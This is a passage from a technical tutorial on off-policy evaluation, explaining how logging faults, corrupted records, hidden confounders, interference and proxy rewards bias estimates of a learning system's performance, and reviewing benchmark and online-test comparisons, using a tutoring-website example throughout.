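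The fault can also come from software that acts after the policy has chosen. Suppose half of the hints fail to load and the site shows worked examples instead, but still records propensities of 0.2 and 0.8. The average weight drops to about 0.69. London and Joachims designed diagnostics of this type in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* and proved that they can detect both insufficient randomisation and propensities that later filtering has made wrong.

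An average weight near 1 can conceal errors that cancel, such as a propensity that is too high for one school and too low for another, so it's worth calculating the average separately for different groups of visits. The check can also miss the fault if the owners use the old policy as the target, with its recorded probabilities, because every weight is then exactly 1. With a target that always shows hints, the average weight is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25.

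### Corrupted records

Individual records can be wrong even when the logging software works. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point to sepsis treatment data taken from doctors' handwritten notes, where entries can be missing or name the wrong drug. They study tests that approve a new policy only if a statistical lower bound on its performance is at least as high as the old policy's performance. To find the worst case, they imagine an attacker who adds invented episodes to the log, and show that a single one can void the guarantee of several such tests. The most damaging episode has the highest possible weight and return.

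One bad record can distort the estimate more when episodes are longer. In a log of 1,000 single visits to the website, no weight exceeds 3.5, so one false visit adds at most about 0.0035 to the estimate. In the ten-problem sessions, the highest possible weight is 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000. If the return is the share of problems solved, one false session among 1,000 could add about 276 to an estimate that should never exceed 1. The weighted version would not exceed 1, but the false session would have nearly all the weight.

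Ozisik and Thomas propose a more robust method for cases where the user can put an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. Capping the weights is one way to limit the effect of corrupted records. The cap would have to be about 10 to keep one bad session in 1,000 from moving the result by more than 0.01. But most of the updated policy's sessions have weights of at least 339, so this cap would remove at least 97% of their weight, and a good policy would probably fail the test.

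Inspecting the most heavily weighted records by hand is worth the small effort. It won't catch every false episode, since a rare but genuine episode can look just like a false one.

### Hidden causes

Statisticians call a hidden cause an *unobserved confounder*. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient with sepsis and undiagnosed heart failure. The heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also complicates the illness. If the heart failure isn't recorded, late antibiotics look worse than they are.

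The same thing can happen on the website. Suppose teachers have marked half of the students as confident. The site shows hints to 28% of these students and to 12% of the others, but the log omits the mark and records a propensity of 0.20 for everyone. Hints work for 95% of confident students and 45% of the others, while worked examples work half of the time for both groups. Confident students receive 70% of the hints, so the recorded success rate for hints is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. If all students received hints, the rate would be 0.70. The updated policy's success rate would have been 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, but the estimate is still 0.71.

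The average weight is exactly 1 in this example because one visit in five contains a hint, which matches the log. The check compares how often each action occurs with how often it should occur. It doesn't use the rewards, and it can't account for a difference between students that the log omits. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, proved more generally that when analysts estimate propensities by counting actions and ignore the hidden cause, the expected average weight is 1 for every target policy.

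They also showed that the estimate can rank a worse policy above a better one. In their simulation, one item pleases 70% of all users, and a niche item pleases everyone in a minority group and nobody else. The behaviour policy uses group membership to show each user the better item most of the time. If the minority is 40% of users and the policy picks the worse item one time in ten, the niche item pleases 86% of the people who see it. The estimate is therefore higher for showing everyone the niche item than for showing everyone the popular one, although the niche item would please only 40% of users and the popular one 70%. The simulated logs contained two million records, so more data would not have helped.

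An action looks better than it is when it goes mostly to people who respond well to it, and worse when it goes mostly to people who respond badly. The overseer can tell which way the estimate is biased only by knowing something about how the actions were chosen.

A system that randomises its own choices can avoid the problem of hidden causes by recording the exact probability it used for each visit. If the website had logged whether that probability was 0.28 or 0.12, importance sampling would have given 0.64 even without the teacher's mark in the log, though the direct method would still have given 0.71. Hidden causes are therefore mainly a danger when people made the decisions or when analysts had to reconstruct the propensities afterwards. Analysts using public data usually had to do this for a long time. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual* (2016) introduced what it describes as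 the first public dataset with accurately logged propensities for learning from logged decisions.

Small hidden influences on decisions bias an estimate much more when episodes are long. Namkoong and colleagues construct a case in which a hidden coin toss alone determines the outcome, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so every policy has a true value of 0.5. The toss also slightly affects each decision, so that action 1 has a probability of 59% after heads and 41% after tails. After one decision, the estimate for always choosing action 1 is 0.59. After ten decisions, it is 0.97, and the estimate for never choosing action 1 is 0.03.

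### Bounding the effect of a hidden cause

Data can't show how strong a hidden cause is, but an analyst can assume a limit on its strength and calculate the best and worst values consistent with the log. This is *sensitivity analysis*. A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, attribute to Tan (2006). It sets a number Γ of at least 1 and assumes that

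1/Γ ≤ [b*/(1 − b*)] / [b/(1 − b)] ≤ Γ

where b is the propensity given what the log records and b* is the propensity given the hidden cause as well. With Γ = 2, the hidden cause can at most double or halve the odds of an action.

On the website, the odds of a hint are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If Γ is 2, the true odds lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so the true propensity lies between 0.11 and 0.33 and a hint's weight between 2.1 and 6.3. The lowest estimate gives failures as much weight as possible and successes as little as possible. The weights of all the hints must still average 3.5, which rules out the most extreme combinations. The success rate then lies between 0.64 and 0.88 for hints and between 0.45 and 0.55 for worked examples, so the updated policy's value lies between 0.583 and 0.781.

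| Assumed limit Γ | Lowest value of the updated policy | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| 1.5 | 0.644 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 0.466 | 0.805 |
| No limit | 0.232 | 0.852 |

These ranges don't account for sampling error. The confident-student example has a Γ of about 1.8, so the range for Γ = 2 contains the true value of 0.64, while the range for Γ = 1.5 just misses it. Because the bounds are only as reliable as the chosen Γ, Namkoong and colleagues advise choosing it with people who know how the decisions were made, such as the doctors.

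It is often easier to ask how large Γ must be before the conclusion fails. The old policy earned 0.56, measured directly from the records. The updated policy's lowest value stays above that until Γ reaches about 2.2. Namkoong and colleagues use the same idea and call it *design sensitivity*.

They tested their bounds on a simulator of sepsis treatment in which a hidden factor influenced only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. Ordinary estimates exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics, although antibiotics really were better. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds still showed antibiotics to be better up to an assumed Γ of 5.6. A simple bound, which just multiplies or divides each weighted return by Γ, lost the conclusion at 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children without any hidden cause, the figures were 2.78 and 1.32. (Their Γ compares any two values of the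 hidden factor with each other, so it isn't on the same scale as the one in the table.)

The width of published bounds therefore depends heavily on the method as well as on Γ. The favourable results also come from simulations that satisfy the method's main assumption, which is that only one decision is affected, at a known step. Namkoong and colleagues say that even a few affected decisions would need a different approach, and that beyond about ten steps poor overlap makes estimation difficult regardless of the approach.

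In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) study systems that run indefinitely. They reweight visits to states instead of whole histories, and assume that past actions don't influence the hidden cause, which could be a fixed trait of the patient or something drawn afresh at each step. Without such a restriction, they argue, the bounds may have to widen exponentially with the number of steps. In their two-state example, where the states give rewards of 1 and 2, the true average reward is 1.5 and lies within the bounds at Γ = 3. This confirms that the method works as intended, but not that the bounds are useful, because any policy in that example must average between 1 and 2.

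*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) provides some evidence from real patients, using the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time. For a range of possible treatment effects, policies learned in the ordinary way from the observational records did harm when judged against the trial, while policies chosen for their worst-case value could improve on the baseline.

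Using a single Γ for everyone is itself a strong assumption. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) relaxes it by allowing some people to have much stronger hidden causes than the rest, or no chance of receiving one of the actions.

### Episodes that affect one another

Suppose a human tutor writes the hints live for a whole class. The tutor can keep up when one visit in five needs a hint, and 80% of hints work. When seven in ten visits need one, the tutor has to rush and only 60% work. The updated policy would then earn 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The estimate from the week 1 log is still 0.71, because the log contains no visits from when the tutor was rushed. This error occurs even though every propensity is correct and the log records every student's circumstances.

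When people compete for something scarce, such as a tutor's time or a nearby driver, the estimate is usually too high for a policy that would use more of it. When help spreads, as when students pass hints on to classmates, the estimate is usually too low for a policy that would give more help.

The owners can look for interference by comparing periods when the site happened to give many hints with periods when it gave few. If the success rate of hints falls as their number rises, episodes are probably affecting one another. A better check is to run the updated policy for every student in randomly chosen classes. Running it on a random tenth of all visits would not reveal the interference, because it would barely add to the tutor's load.

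### A reward that measures the wrong thing

The website's owners presumably want students to learn arithmetic, but a hint can earn the reward by giving the answer away. Suppose that on a test a month later, the success rate is 0.6 for students who saw worked examples and 0.4 for those who saw hints. On that measure, the old policy scores 0.56 and the updated policy 0.46. The estimate of 0.71 is therefore correct for the recorded reward but supports the wrong decision.

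Stand-ins are common because the outcome that matters is often slow or expensive to measure. Gazi and colleagues mention that in health applications the reward may be the value of a biomarker. Checking the weights can't reveal a bad stand-in, since they depend only on the actions. But this also means the same weights work for any outcome, so if the owners test a random sample of students a month later, they can reweight those results without repeating the experiment.

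The average can also rise while a minority is harmed. The updated policy raises the week 1 average by 0.15, which could mean a gain of 0.15 for everyone, or a gain of 0.25 for four students in five and a loss of 0.25 for the fifth. Kallus and Zhou recommend separate estimates for groups that need protection. They also suggest using an off-policy estimate to decide whether a randomised trial is worthwhile, not to replace one. Similarly, a NeurIPS (2020) meta-reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper said of its diabetes simulation that a mathematical guarantee does not replace the field's safety requirements, and that the treatment would still need medical oversight.

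### Checks beyond the average weight

| Fault on the website | True value | Expected estimate | Average weight | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy never shows hints | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Average weight |
| Hint propensity logged as 0.20, really 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.16 | Average weight |
| Confident students get more hints | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Running the updated policy on random visits |
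| Tutor overloaded by hints | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Running it for whole classes |
| Hints give answers away | 0.46 on the later test | 0.71 | 1.00 | Giving the later test |

The effective sample size drops when a few heavily weighted episodes dominate the estimate. It works best alongside the average weight, which has an expected value of 1 when the propensities are correct. In the log of ten worked examples, the effective sample size was a reassuring ten, but the average weight of 0.375 shows that something is missing. Neither figure is reliable for the ten-problem sessions. Even with correct propensities, the average weight in a log of 1,000 sessions has a standard error of about 3.5, so a value far from 1 does not show that anything is wrong. The owners should instead check the ratios for individual decisions, since each of those also averages 1.

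A more demanding check compares the estimated return of the policy now running with its observed average return. The estimate has to use records from a different policy, because a policy's own records all have a weight of 1 and would reproduce the observed average. The website could keep the old policy on a random share of visits and use those records to estimate the updated policy's return. In the confident-student example, the estimate would be 0.71 and the observed average 0.64. With 1,000 visits under each policy and weighted importance sampling, the gap is about 2.7 times the typical error, which is large enough to investigate.

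Since both policies run over the same period, a change in conditions can't explain a gap between the two figures. Agreement is reassuring only about the current policy, because the next update may favour actions that have less logged data or for which hidden causes have a stronger effect. Both figures also use the same recorded reward, so comparing them can't reveal whether that reward is flawed.

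Planned randomisation prevents several of these faults. If the site gives every action a probability of at least 0.05 and records the exact probability each time, every action has support, hidden causes can't bias the reweighted estimate, and no one-step weight can exceed 20. Agarwal and Kakade suggest that owners who already know which policy they want to evaluate follow it with a fixed probability, such as one half. Mixing the old and updated policies equally would show hints on 45% of visits. Each logged visit would then be worth about 0.80 of a visit logged under the updated policy, compared with 0.39 under the old policy alone. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) optimises the logging probabilities together with a reward model, whose predictions it subtracts before weighting, to reduce noise in the comparison.

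Randomising actions that affect people can harm them, burden them or drive them away, as Gazi and colleagues point out, and someone who deletes a health app provides no more records. Nobody should randomise over a dose that might kill the patient. For actions like that, the overseer has to rely on evidence from outside the log, or forbid them regardless of the estimate.

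## How close the estimates have come to measured performance

An estimate can pass every check on its weights and still be wrong. Measuring its error requires running the target policy and recording the reward it receives. Researchers have done this in simulators, where a bad policy does no harm, and on commercial websites that were already running both the target policy and the policy that collected the data. The broadest comparisons date from 2018 to 2021, so their rankings of methods are partly out of date, but newer work still uses their tasks and error measures.

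### Thirty-three estimators in eight simulated environments

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments. The simplest is an abstract graph with episodes of 4 or 16 steps, and one version of it hides part of the state from the estimator. The hardest is the Atari racing game Enduro, with 1,000 steps and only the screen image as input. A grid and a car that has to climb a hill fall between these in difficulty, and some versions describe them by exact position and others by pixels.

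The researchers ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value and repeated every experiment ten times. They measured error as the mean squared error divided by the square of the true value. On the website, a typical error of 0.04 around a true value of 0.71 would give about 0.003 on this measure.

No estimator was consistently the most accurate. MAGIC, which blends estimates that switch from the doubly robust correction to the model at different points in the episode, did best. With fitted Q-evaluation as its model, its error was within 10% of the lowest in 30.0% of the conditions tested. The figure was 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone, 19.0% for the state-visit weights of Liu, Tang and colleagues, and 4.7% for the best form of importance sampling (weighted and per-decision).

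Which method comes closest depends largely on the conditions. Voloshin and colleagues recommend importance sampling only for short episodes and similar policies. Every method did worse on long episodes, but state-visit weights were much more accurate than importance sampling on very long ones. When the policies differed a lot and the log was small, direct methods did best, and the hybrids (doubly robust estimators and their relatives) caught up as the log grew. The hybrids were far better on the graph with hidden state, where the model was badly wrong. Randomness in the environment favoured the direct methods. In Enduro, none of the direct methods convincingly beat a plain average of the behaviour policy's returns.

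People often treat doubly robust estimation as the safe default, and these results don't support that.

One of their experiments is especially relevant to a system that changes in small steps. They measured mismatch as the largest possible ratio raised to the power of the episode's length, and reached the same mismatch in two ways. Lengthening the episodes increased the error tenfold, while making the policies more different increased it a hundredfold.

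The website example may explain why. In its ten-problem sessions, raising the hint rate from 20% to 70% gave a largest possible weight of about 276,000 and a mean squared weight of about 12,200. If the rate rises only from 20% to 25%, a session needs about 56 problems to reach the same largest possible weight, but the mean squared weight is then only 2.4 because that largest weight almost never occurs.

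These experiments leave out some common difficulties. Voloshin and colleagues kept every policy random enough to guarantee support, and most of their environments are deterministic.

### Getting the value right and getting the order right

Suppose one estimator gives the website's old policy 0.76 and the updated one 0.91. Both figures are 0.20 too high, but the estimator ranks the better policy higher. Another estimator gives 0.65 and 0.62. Each figure is off by only 0.09, but it ranks them in the wrong order. The right order is enough for choosing between two versions, but tracking a system's performance over time requires accurate values.

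Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a benchmark called DOPE to compare off-policy estimates with measured performance. Its tasks are mostly simulated robots that walk, swim or handle objects. Each task comes with 10 to 96 policies of varying quality, and the team ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value. They report the absolute error of the estimates and their rank correlation with the true values (1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation, −1 for a reversed order). They also report *regret*, which is how much worse the policy with the highest estimate is than the best one available, scaled so that picking the best policy gives 0 and picking the worst gives 1.

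Results depended heavily on the log. In one group of tasks, the logs cover the possible situations well and the policies learned from those same logs. In the other, the logs are narrower, for example a few human demonstrations, and the policies learned elsewhere. Fu and colleagues put the rank correlation at 0.69 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. These are the medians over the second group's tasks:

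| Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| State-visit weights (BestDICE) | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| State-visit weights (variational power method) | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Importance sampling | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The errors are in each task's own reward units, which vary widely, so only their order is very informative. Importance sampling had the largest median error in estimating a policy's performance, but the policies it picked had the lowest median regret. The regret ranking is a little fragile, because fitted Q-evaluation has the lowest mean regret across tasks.

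Importance sampling also ranked policies badly in the group with better logs, with a median correlation of −0.17. But on one task in that group, which was to make a simulated human run, its correlation was 0.91, compared with −0.02 for one version of fitted Q-evaluation.

DOPE is a hard test for importance sampling because it does not provide the propensities. Fu and colleagues had to estimate them from the log, and they added noise to deterministic target policies. A system that records its own propensities should do better than these figures suggest, though the benchmark does not measure by how much.

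The choice of log could matter more than the choice of estimator. On one task, a simulated running animal, importance sampling had a regret of 0.05 with a log from a mediocre policy and 0.73 when the log also included an expert's episodes, although the policies being ranked were the same. The second figure has a standard deviation of 0.42, so luck may explain part of the gap. Fu and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was reliably robust to such changes. In their experience, all methods work better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy. A system that updates gradually and explores a little is close to that case.

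The two benchmarks gave different results for learned simulators, which predict the next situation and reward and then run the target policy inside the prediction. Voloshin and colleagues found them among the worst direct methods in complex environments, because small errors build up over a long episode. In DOPE's better-logged tasks, the most accurate estimator was a learned simulator that predicts the parts of the next situation one after another. Its median rank correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.64 for a simpler design. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) named another learned simulator, from 2024, as the state of the art on DOPE. The poor reputation of learned simulators is probably due in large part to the particular models people had tried.

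### Comparisons with online tests

Simulators can be run as often as needed, but they don't involve real users. In an online test, a company randomly assigns visitors to the current policy or a new one. Analysts can then use the current policy's log to estimate what the new policy would have earned, and compare the estimate with what the new policy earned over the same days.

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compares offline estimates with the results of 39 online tests at the advertising company Criteo, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. Each action is a ranked list of products, and so many lists are possible that the importance weights become enormous. Capping the weights reduces the noise but leaves out part of the new policy's reward. In one test, the cap had to be below about 10² to keep the noise smaller than a 1%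 change in performance, but above 10²³ to guarantee that the bias stayed under 1%.

They settled on a cap of 100 and tried to correct for what it removed. The usual correction divides by the sum of the capped weights, as weighted importance sampling does. Gilotte and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose 10% of visitors are registered customers, who are worth 10 each under the current policy, and the rest are worth 1, for an average of 1.9. A new policy raises the registered customers' value to 12, so the true average becomes 2.1. It does so by showing them products that the current policy rarely shows, and the cap removes 30% of the weight for this group alone. The correction then spreads the loss over everyone and gives

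(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8

which makes an improvement look like a setback. Correcting within each group gives 12 for registered customers and 2.1 overall. They tested this idea with groups of visitors of similar expected value, and then with a separate correction for every single display.

| Estimator | Correlation with the measured change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
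|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights, no correction | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One correction for everyone | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Correction within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Correction for each display | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Almost half of the improvements predicted by the best of these estimators turned out to be neutral or harmful. With only 39 tests, the 56% could easily be 45% or 65%, and the last method's small lead over the third in that column may well be chance. The tests also include only changes that someone at the company thought worth trying online.

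Gilotte and colleagues care most about the last column because, they argue, a missed improvement is lost for good, while a falsely favourable estimate wastes only one online test. This argument assumes that updates are tested online first. If a system installed its own updates whenever the estimate looked favourable, the 44% that weren't improvements would reach all users.

A comparison at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent is closer to the monitoring problem because both policies were learning. In *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, Narita, Yasui and Yata (2021) used a seven-day test in which two algorithms chose among about 55 designs for ads in a mobile game. The contextual algorithm used the user's characteristics, while the simpler one didn't. Both updated every six hours and stayed fixed in between, so the week contains 28 versions of each. The simpler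 algorithm's log held 40,101,050 ad displays and the contextual algorithm's held 299,342. For each version and each of four campaigns, they estimated the contextual algorithm's click rate from the simpler algorithm's log and compared it with the measured rate.

The typical error was 73% of the measured click rate for importance sampling and about 65% for a standard doubly robust estimator. The paper's own version of the doubly robust estimator reduced it to 57%. This version fits the reward model on one half of the log and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Unlike a simple split, it uses every record in the final estimate. Using the true propensities instead of estimated ones changed the errors by less than one percentage point.

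Part of the 57% error, which seems too large for telling two ad policies apart, comes from noise in the measured rates. The 299,342 displays were spread over 28 versions and four campaigns, or about 2,700 per comparison. If 1% of displays led to a click (the actual rate is confidential), each measured rate would rest on about 27 clicks, and chance alone would produce a typical error of about 19%. At a click rate of 0.5%, the typical error would be 27%. The ranking of the estimators is therefore more trustworthy than the size of their errors. These are also six-hour figures, and an average over the whole week would contain less noise.

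Narita and colleagues also estimated that a policy choosing the most promising design for each user would raise the click rate by 30% in one of three campaigns. They report no measured value to compare with this estimate, and the errors above are a reason to test it before relying on it.

Most company data of this kind is private, but *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) published logs from several policies that ran on the same Japanese fashion site, ZOZOTOWN. Anyone can use one policy's log to estimate another's performance and check the estimate against the other policy's own log.

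Off-policy estimates can also improve the online test itself. Suppose the website gives each of its two policies 25 visits in week 1. If the owners compared the plain averages, they would pick the worse policy about 13% of the time. But both policies show both actions, so the owners could pool all 50 visits, calculate one success rate for each action, and weight those rates by each policy's probabilities. They would then pick the worse policy only about 1% of the time, because an unlucky run of visits with worked examples would lower both estimates and much of the error would cancel in the difference. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) builds on this effect with an estimator that compares two algorithms in steps, through a hypothetical one halfway between them, and reports fewer wrong choices than with plain averages or standard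 off-policy estimators.

### Choosing an estimator when the truth is unknown

All of these comparisons rank the estimators after the target policy's performance has been measured. An overseer has to choose an estimator and its settings before then, and the usual method of testing on held-out data doesn't work, because held-out episodes from the log show what the behaviour policy earned, not what the target policy would earn. Voloshin and colleagues say that tuning is impractical because there is no validation signal. They kept one group of settings for each estimator in each environment.

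Published errors don't always reflect the difficulty of choosing an estimator's settings without knowing the true values. *HOPE* (2023), a study of off-policy evaluation for tutoring software and healthcare, ran fitted Q-evaluation with four stopping rules and reported results for the rule whose estimates were closest to the true values on average. This choice favors fitted Q-evaluation, a rival to the study's own method, but no one monitoring a real system could make it. Fu and colleagues tuned one of their estimators on the true values of a single task and kept those settings for all the other tasks, which is easier to defend.

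In fitted Q-evaluation, each prediction of the value model should equal the next reward plus the discounted next prediction. The average squared gap between the two sides can be computed from the log alone, but it is an unreliable substitute for a comparison with measured performance, because a wrong model can have a smaller gap than the right one.

Suppose a student is equally likely to be stuck or not stuck after the first problem, always fails the second problem if stuck, and always solves it otherwise. Only the second problem earns a reward. The correct predictions are 0.5 at the start, then 0 or 1. The gap is always 0.5 at the first step and 0 at the second, so the squared gaps add up to 0.25. A model that predicts 0.5 at the start and then 0.25 or 0.75 has a gap of 0.25 at both steps, for a total of only 0.125. The check penalises the correct model because its second prediction fully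 reflects whether the student is stuck.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tried a similar measure for ranking policies and found that it performed poorly. The paper suggests that the gap reflects the quality of the value model more than that of the policy. It also found that value estimates had lower errors when they came from a separate model, fitted after training to evaluate the finished policy, than when they came from the model the learning algorithm built during training. An overseer should therefore be wary of a system's own forecast of its performance.

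With a simulator, there is a way around the luck. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026), which proposes a procedure for choosing among candidate models, scores the winners by starting from 1,024 opening situations and running the target policy twice from each. If the model predicts v and the two runs return G₁ and G₂, the product

(v − G₁)(v − G₂)

averages out to the squared error of v, because the luck in one run is unrelated to the luck in the other. A log can't provide this. Each student starts a session once, under whichever policy was acting, and nobody can send the same student back to try again.

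Voloshin and colleagues turned their results into a decision tree for choosing an estimator, based on the length of the episodes, the difference between the policies and the likely quality of the model. They note that users will often be unable to apply it, since there is no easy way to tell how wrong a model is, and advise choosing the simpler method when in doubt. Running two estimators with different weaknesses takes little extra effort and can expose a problem, although two estimators that agree may both be wrong because of the same fault in the log.

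A system that keeps learning can build its own record of how close the estimates come to measured performance. If the website keeps its previous policy on a random share of visits, as suggested earlier, each update yields one estimate and one measured value. A system that updates every two hours would produce 84 of these pairs in a week. The owners could then use whichever estimator has come closest, and would know its typical error under their own conditions. The record covers only the kind of update the system has made so far, so after a week of small changes it would be little help in judging the estimate for an update that suddenly tripled the share of hints.

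## What changes when the episodes come from a system that is learning

Most of the examples so far used a log from a fixed policy. A learning system changes its policy in response to earlier episodes, so what it records today depends partly on past luck. The policy an overseer wants to evaluate is also usually one the learner chose because it did well in the same log. Recorded propensities deal with most of the dependence on earlier episodes, but not with the problem of choosing and evaluating a policy on the same log.

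### How early luck biases the plain average

Suppose the website tries out a new hint that works for half of all students. It gives the hint to one student, and then to the next student with probability 0.9 if the first solves the problem and 0.1 otherwise. Across these two students, the success rate among the recorded hints is 0.40 on average, although the true rate is 0.50. The estimate is too low because the website usually tries the hint again after a success, which tends to pull the average back towards 0.50, but rarely tries it again after a failure.

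*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows the same bias in a simulated trial that adapts only once. The trial has two actions with identical rewards. It picks between them with equal probability for the first half, then gives 90% of the visits in the second half to whichever has the higher average so far. Each action's final average is, in expectation, lower than its true mean reward. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) points out that a reward model fitted to such a log has the same bias, which also biases the direct method's estimates.

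Importance sampling removes the bias. To estimate the value of always showing the new hint, we give the first visit a weight of 1 and the new hint on the second visit a weight of 1/0.9 or 1/0.1, depending on the first result. The second visit then contributes 0.50 on average whatever the first result was. The first visit also contributes 0.50 on average, so the estimate averages 0.50.

The same argument works for any number of updates. Write bₜ for the policy in use at visit t. It can depend on every earlier visit, but the site settles it before visit t begins. Given that past, the expected weighted reward in situation s is

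Σₐ bₜ(a|s) × [π(a|s) / bₜ(a|s)] × r(s, a) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a)

The right-hand side doesn't contain bₜ, so the estimate from each visit is correct on average regardless of what the learner has done so far. The mean of many such estimates is also correct on average, even when they depend on one another. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) calls this correction inverse propensity weighting and describes it as standard for adaptive designs.

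The argument requires a target policy π fixed without looking at these visits, and the propensity in force at each visit, not the learner's average over the week. A health app that adjusts to one person during the day needs a new propensity at every decision, since Gazi and colleagues define such a policy as a function of the person's whole history. Hadad and colleagues add that the divisor must not be random, so weighted importance sampling keeps a small bias. The doubly robust estimator stays unbiased if the reward model for each visit uses only earlier visits. Splitting the log at random is good enough when the behaviour policy is fixed, but here it would let the model use later visits, where the learner's choices depended on the visit being evaluated.

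### Why the usual standard error can mislead

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. In the two-stage trial, suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the trial runs for 10,000 visits. If an action leads at halfway, its importance-sampling estimate has a standard error of about 0.012. If it trails, its second-half weights are 10 and the standard error is about 0.024. Over many trials, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, which isn't normal however long each trial runs.

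The standard error also depends on whether an action's early results were lucky or unlucky. If they were lucky, the estimate tends to be too high and the standard error is small. A 95% lower bound, calculated as the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, should exceed the true value in 5% of trials, but in a long trial of this design it does so in about 5.9%. The excess is small, but this learner adapts only once and never takes a propensity below 0.1. When propensities fall towards zero, the tails get heavier.

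Hadad and colleagues' remedy is to give the noisy visits less influence. They multiply each visit's weighted reward by a second weight, h, and divide by the sum of the h's:

Σₜ hₜ × (weighted reward at visit t) / Σₜ hₜ

The simplest choice makes hₜ proportional to the square root of the propensity. The square root is about 0.71 in the first half of the trial, and 0.95 or 0.32 in the second half, depending on which action led at halfway. Both halves then contribute the same variance whichever action led, so the standardised estimate is normal in a long trial and the lower bound fails in the intended 5% of trials. Like weighted importance sampling, this estimator has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

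The tests used three actions, up to 100,000 steps and a learner whose probability of choosing each action could not fall below a slowly shrinking minimum. When the actions clearly differed, the learner tried the worst one only about 50 times, but intervals around the adaptively weighted estimates contained the true value about as often as they should. When the actions were similar or identical, ordinary intervals around the plain average contained it far too rarely. The plain average often had the smaller typical error, though, so an overseer may reasonably prefer it for the estimate and the adaptively weighted method for the interval.

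With many situations, the right h is harder to find because the noise depends on the situation as well as the action. In *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) estimate each visit's standard deviation from earlier visits, reweighted to represent the policy now in use, and set h to the inverse of that estimate. They turned 57 public classification datasets into learning problems of 10,000 rounds, in which the learner guessed a category and received a noisy reward for being right. Across four target policies, their 95% intervals contained the true value more reliably than those of any alternative, with the ordinary doubly robust estimator second. The advantage was greatest when the target policy was unlike the learner's or the reward model was poor. Each dataset had only 64 repetitions, so a measured coverage near 95% is uncertain by almost three percentage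 points. The test was still a hard one because, on the schedule they describe, the learner chose at random in only about seven of the 10,000 rounds.

The weights that give the most accurate estimate don't necessarily give the most reliable confidence interval. In tests on 86 datasets, Zhan and colleagues' weights reduced the typical error of the doubly robust estimator in most cases and halved it in many. Weights that vary by situation gave the best results. But in a simulation where all actions were equally good, only their simpler weights gave intervals with the right coverage.

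All these results assume that conditions stay the same. If they change, adaptive weighting changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a hint works for 80% of students in the first half of the log and 60% in the second, an average of 70%. With the square-root weights above, the estimate would centre on about 69% if the system gave hints more often over time, and about 74% if it gave them less often. Equal weights would give 70% on average in both cases, but with more noise.

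### The policy that looks best in the log

Suppose we evaluate only the action that was leading halfway through the two-stage trial. Its 95% lower bound exceeds its true value in about 9.2% of trials with equal weights and 8.8% with adaptive weights. Better weights hardly help because we used the same logged data to choose which action to evaluate.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a learner compares 100 policies that would all earn 0.60, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 will be about 0.725 on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. With ten candidates it would be about 0.68, and with a thousand about 0.76.

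Picking the policy with the highest estimate may still be sensible. If the candidates' true values also varied around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chosen policy would have an estimate of about 0.777 and a true value of about 0.689. It would be much better than the average candidate, though its estimate would be 0.089 too high. Estimates from a single log also tend to share errors, which reduces the overestimate. If the errors of every pair of the 100 equal candidates had a correlation of 0.75, the average highest estimate would fall from 0.725 to about 0.66.

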